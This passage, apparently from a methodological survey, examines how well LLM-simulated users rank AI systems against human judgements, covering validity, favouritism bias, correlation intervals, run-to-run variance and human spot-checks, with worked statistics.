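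A bias that is the same for both systems doesn't change their order. If people succeed 70% of the time with A and 60% with B, a simulated user that adds 10 points to both gives 80% and 70%, and A stays ahead. But a simulated user that adds 5 points to A and 20 to B gives 75% and 80%, which puts B first. Leakage could easily cause this if A asks precise questions and B asks vague ones.

The size of the bias therefore matters less than how much it varies between systems. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model that played the customer, one system's success rate moved by nearly 9 points. The same shift in every system would have left the order unchanged, but they tested only one system.

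### Matching results and matching conversations

Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, distinguish two kinds of validity for simulated users. Simulated users have concurrent validity if an evaluation with them gives the same results as one with real users, and content validity if their conversations resemble real ones. They argue that researchers usually check only concurrent validity.

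Their own experiment compared the content of about 1,000 real chatbot conversations with those of seven kinds of simulated user given the same tasks. Real users wrote 150 words per conversation on average, and six of the seven simulated users wrote at least twice as much. The simulated users were also easier to satisfy. This suggests that scores based on them will be too high, but the experiment doesn't show whether the order of systems would change.

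The two kinds of validity can come apart. Zerhoudi (2026), in *SimEval-IR*, tested this on web search with four programs that imitate how people click on results. To measure realism, he trained a classifier to tell their sessions from 1,257 real ones. He then had each program rank ten artificial search engines of known quality and compared its order with the correct one, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

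A τ of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 is the value expected by chance, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. Ten search engines form 45 pairs.

| How the program clicks | Classifier score (0.5 = cannot tell it from people) | τ | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| By position and relevance | 0.577 | 0.778 | 5 |
| By position only | 0.747 | −0.067 | 24 |
| Reads down the list until satisfied | 0.768 | 0.822 | 4 |
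| Imitates a language model's habits | 0.804 | 0.956 | 1 |

The least realistic program was best at ranking the search engines. The second most realistic did no better than chance because it clicked on high positions regardless of result quality. Across 48 combinations of program, dataset and random seed, the classifier's realism score was almost unrelated to ranking quality (r = 0.09). A narrower measure of realism, the difference between programs and people in how far down the list they clicked, was more closely related to it (r = −0.43). Smaller differences went with better rankings.

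The test was easier than one with people, because the three programs that did well chose their clicks partly by the same relevance judgements that determined the correct order. But the second program failed because it didn't react to what the system did, and a simulated user that restates its whole request whatever the system asks has the same problem.

A system can also get the same score with simulated users who behave differently. *UserProxyBench* (2026) had different models play the customer for the same GPT-5.5 system. In a telecom setting, the system scored 0.947 with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini as the customer, although Sonnet scored 0.474 and GPT-4.1 mini 0.737 on how faithfully they played the part. The simulated customers' most common fault across the benchmark was revealing information too early, which happened 480 times and changed the success rate by 4 points on average.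 Pursuing the wrong goal happened 134 times and lowered it by about 52 points.

An evaluator who looked only at success rates would therefore miss most of the leakage. The leakage may be harmless in customer service, where a capable system would have obtained the information anyway. It is more worrying in a test of clarifying questions, where the answer is supposed to depend on the missing information.

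### Seven systems and a hundred tasks

BIRD-Interact provides the closest check on clarification itself. Huo and colleagues had human experts replace the simulated user and talk to seven systems on 100 randomly chosen tasks. They correlated the systems' success rates in these conversations with their success rates with simulated users. The correlation was stronger for the two-step simulated user, which classifies a question before answering it, than for the single-step one.

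A correlation from seven points is very uncertain. To get an approximate 95% interval, one can transform the correlation *r* into a quantity whose error is roughly normal:

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) ÷ (1 − *r*)], with standard error 1 ÷ √(*n* − 3)

With *n* = 7 the standard error is 0.5, so the interval is *z* ± 0.98. Converting the ends back into correlations gives the last column.

| Model playing the user | Design | Correlation with experts | Approximate 95% interval |
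|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | two steps | 0.84 | 0.24 to 0.98 |
| GPT-4o | single step | 0.61 | −0.26 to 0.93 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | two steps | 0.79 | 0.09 to 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | single step | 0.54 | −0.36 to 0.92 |

The intervals for the two designs overlap almost completely. The result for GPT-4o with two steps is compatible with a simulated user that orders systems nearly as experts do, and also with one whose ordering barely matches theirs. The reported p-value of 0.02 is evidence only that the correlation is not zero. If Huo and colleagues had found the same correlation of 0.84 with 34 systems, the lower end of the interval would be about 0.70.

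The two-step design gave the higher correlation with both models, which is mildly encouraging, but all four correlations use the same seven results from the experts, and those results are noisy. In the conversational version of the full benchmark, the seven systems solved between 14.5% and 25.0% of the first parts of the tasks, and adjacent systems in the ranking were at most 3.5 points apart. On 100 tasks, a success rate near 20% has a standard error of 4 points. Giving every system the same tasks cancels some of that noise, but a second group of experts might well have produced a different order for several adjacent systems.

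A correlation like this also measures how close the points lie to a straight line, so it can stay high even if two similar systems swap places. A high correlation is better evidence that the simulated user can tell strong systems from weak ones than that it can pick the better of two strong ones.

*DV-World* (2026), a benchmark for systems that make charts, reports a similar correlation of 0.86 between its simulated user and human ratings (p < 0.04). A p-value that large for so strong a correlation suggests that it was also calculated from only a few data points.

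### Ratings from 909 conversations

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of simulated users with people, on tasks in which clarification is only one part of the conversation. In the study, 107 crowd workers held 909 conversations with nine systems, 450 about maths problems and 459 about writing a document. The workers rated their conversations from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in new conversations with the same systems, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated those.

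When the simulated user had only a description of the task, its ratings had a rank correlation with people's ratings of 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Dou and colleagues then gave it a profile of each person, extracted by GPT-4o from that person's real conversation. A profile could include what the person knew, what they wanted in the document, how they wrote and how they behaved in conversation. The best profiles raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70, and both increases were statistically significant.

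The profiles also made the conversations more realistic. In the maths task, people wrote 15.5 words per message, the simulated user without a profile wrote 89.5, and the one with the best profile wrote 23.5. The part of the profile that helped most in maths described behaviour, such as message length, how often the person asked for clarification and how they gave feedback. Imitating only someone's writing style had little effect on agreement with human ratings.

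These correlations are weaker evidence about the order of systems than they appear, because Dou and colleagues calculated them over 27 groups of conversations, each combining one system with one difficulty level or one type of document. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings on harder problems, the correlation goes up even if the two disagree about which system is best.

In the document task, people rated all the systems about equally except for two weak models from the Phi-3 family. A simulated user could correlate well with people's ratings just by rating those two low. When Dou and colleagues later used their best simulated user to compare 18 systems on documents, Phi-3 Medium got a conversation rating of 5.57 and the other 17 got between 8.82 and 9.10, so the order of those 17 depends on differences of a few hundredths of a point.

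The profiles may also contain information about the systems. If a person struggled with a maths concept because a system explained it badly, the profile would record the difficulty as a trait of the person, and a simulated conversation with the same system would tend to go badly too. Some of the improvement could come from this information rather than from better imitation of the person.

Differences between people's ratings also limit how closely a simulated user can agree with them. In Dou and colleagues' data, 42% of the 186 pairs of people who had worked with the same system on the same type of document topic gave conversation ratings more than one point apart. When ratings differ this much, a simulated user can closely match only their averages.

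### Ten deliberate faults

Many evaluators choose a simulated user by its score on some measure of quality, so it matters whether those measures can detect a bad one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), from UCLA and the model-ranking company Arena, tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They started with real sessions in which people worked with AI systems on apps, games and documents. They extracted a profile of each person and replayed the session twice with a simulated user, once normally and once with one of ten deliberate faults.

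| What the fault affects | Faults |
|---|---|
| Comparisons between systems | favours one system; stays dissatisfied because the original user was |
| Resemblance to people as a group | approves broken work; stops too early; states all requirements at the start |
| Resemblance to one person | pursues a different goal; forgets requirements; writes in another style; debugs the system's code; switches language |

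They then applied four existing sets of quality measures, and counted a fault as detected if at least one measure in the set reliably gave the spoiled replays a lower score. The sets from SimulatorArena and the SWE-Together benchmark each detected six faults, and VISTA detected five. The index that Zhou and colleagues built for τ-bench detected none, but it was designed for customer service and may not suit this kind of work.

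Some faults improved the scores. When the simulated users approved broken work, VISTA's best measure scored the faulty group above the normal one in 99% of comparisons. Cutting conversations short made the group look more like real people on several measures, because the normal simulated user talked longer than people did.

All four sets missed the fault that matters most for ranking, a simulated user that excuses one system's errors and praises its work. Such a user can sound right and pursue the right goal in every conversation, so measures of resemblance are unlikely to detect the problem. Similar favoritism may also arise unintentionally. In the consultations of Ye and colleagues, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swapped places in the ranking when GPT-5.4 became the simulated user and judge.

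Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. One of them directly checks whether the simulated user ranks the systems in the same order as a trusted reference. Favouritism lowered that agreement by 0.04 on Kendall's τ, with a 95% interval of 0.02 to 0.08. It lowered the corresponding SimulatorArena measure by 0.03, with an interval that just included zero, so that measure missed the fault, though the two results differed very little. The researchers chose both the faults and the measures, which gives their own set an advantage.

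Checking whether simulated users rank systems correctly requires a trusted ranking for comparison. An evaluator who already had one for the systems being tested would not need simulated users, so in practice the check has to use older systems that people have already compared. The result applies to new systems only if the simulated user treats them the same way as the older ones, and favouritism would prevent that.

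Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions and nine systems. Each column of the table runs from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user | Ranking of systems | Resemblance to people as a group | Resemblance to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their profile method, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena's method, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Their profile method, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
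| Their profile method, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench's method, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a model trained to play users | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulated user led in all three columns. SimulatorArena's method ranked the systems best, with a τ of 0.67, which means it put about 6 of the 36 pairs among the nine systems in the wrong order. The method with Claude Sonnet 5, which has the best overall score, had a τ of 0.44 and got about 10 pairs wrong. Guessing would get about 18 wrong. The reference order came from real users' reactions to the systems in separate sessions, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both those reactions and the simulated ones. Any bias it has towards a system would make the agreement look better than it is.

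One replay shows how a simulated user can fail to distinguish two systems. The user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One system delivered the two image files, while the other delivered only prompts to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both results "perfect". No one had introduced a fault in this replay. A simulated user that is equally happy with a good and a poor clarifying question would hide the difference between two systems in the same way.

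### Training and testing with the same simulated user

A system trained with a simulated user also has an advantage when it is evaluated with that user. Chen and colleagues' ACT models were trained with their simulated user, but the models tuned with the two rival methods were not, so some of ACT's lead in the simulated conversations could come from this training.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, measured how large this advantage can be. They trained versions of one small model with 3 billion parameters that differed only in the simulated user they were trained with. One simulated user was a language model told to play a human. Another had been fine-tuned on messages that people had sent to chatbots. The researchers tested every version with several simulated users, including one fine-tuned on a later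 set of human messages that no version had encountered in training. The scores run from 0 to 100.

| Simulated user in the test | Before training | Trained with the role-playing user | Trained with the fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned, not met in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

The role-playing user rated the two trained versions as equal, while the fine-tuned users put them almost 10 points apart. In a study, 283 people wrote blog posts, stories and personal statements. They preferred the version trained with the fine-tuned user 57.3% of the time, which agrees with the fine-tuned users' ratings.

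People preferred the version trained with the role-playing user to the untrained model only 50.6% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. That version had appeared to gain 20 points when tested with the role-playing user and still appeared to gain 12 with an unfamiliar simulated user, so switching users revealed only part of the problem. The same two language models supplied the training rewards and the scores in these tests, so the version may also have learned to produce responses those models score highly.

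The study is about writing help, but the remedy also applies to clarifying questions. Chen and colleagues' comparison would be more convincing if the methods came out in the same order with a simulated user built on a different model and given a different prompt. A different judge would also be worth using, except where a program can check the answer, as in AmbigSQL.

### How much a second run changes

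Two identical runs of a simulated evaluation give different scores, so one system's small lead over another may be only run-to-run variation. Some of this variation does not come from the simulated user. *WatchPoint* (2026) tested a coding model twice on 980 web-development tasks with randomness set to the minimum, and 113 tasks (11.5%) changed between pass and fail before the simulated user had said anything.

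Average scores are steadier because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. *AgentPersonaBench* (2026) ran two GPT-6 models three times each and found standard deviations of at most 2.0 points. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) ran two other models three times each, with a fresh simulated user each time, and found standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points. The two models stayed in the same order.

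If each system's score has a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the difference between two systems' scores has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Two equally good systems could then plausibly finish up to 5.5 points apart in a single run, or about 3.2 points apart if each is averaged over three runs. In Chen and colleagues' Abg-CoQA results, supervised tuning and naive DPO are 1.5 points apart. Even with a standard deviation of 1.21, two equally good systems would differ by at least that much about 38% of the time.

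Results on individual tasks are much less stable than averages. In the conversations of *AgentPersonaBench*, agreement between repeated runs on which tasks a model passed had a kappa of only 0.46 or 0.47. An evaluator can say that one system does better overall, but needs many requests of a particular kind, or repeated runs, to say that it handles that kind better.

However, repeating a run cannot reveal a bias, because a simulated user that always favours the same system will produce the same wrong order every time, with very small margins of error.

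### Checking a smaller set with people

Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users to compare many systems, then having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard cases. Evaluators would report whether the order of the systems and the main conclusions stay the same. If several simulated users agree, the result is less likely to depend on one model or prompt. Zhou and colleagues' own human study used only one system, so it can't show how often the order would stay the same.

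The smaller set can't be very small. If two systems each succeed with about 60% of people, the 95% margin on the difference between them is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ *n*)

where *n* is the number of human conversations per system. With 100 conversations each, the margin is about 14 points, and with 400 it is about 7. SimulatorArena's 909 conversations cost around $10,000, so 400 conversations for each of two systems would cost a little under $9,000 at the same rate.

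For clarifying questions, the choice of requests matters as much as their number. A random sample of 100 turns from PACIFIC's validation set would include only about 16 ambiguous requests, so a human check should include many more of these, along with enough clear requests to catch systems that ask needlessly. It should also concentrate on pairs of systems that ask in different ways, such as one that asks often and one that seldom does, because their biases are most likely to differ.

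The people's results can also correct the simulated scores:

corrected score = simulated score on all requests + average of (human result − simulated result) on the checked requests

Suppose that system A scores 80% with simulated users on all requests and system B scores 74%. On the checked requests, A scores 79% with simulated users and 63% with people, while B scores 75% and 69%. Subtracting these gaps of 16 and 6 points from the scores on all requests gives corrected scores of 64% for A and 68% for B, so the order reverses.

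This correction removes the bias, but it makes the estimate more precise than the human results alone only if human and simulated outcomes correlate above roughly 0.5 across requests. Two runs of the same simulated conversations agree with a kappa of about 0.46, so the correlation with human outcomes is unlikely to be that high. For close comparisons, most of the evidence would then have to come from the human conversations, and the simulation would mainly serve to decide which systems are worth testing with people.
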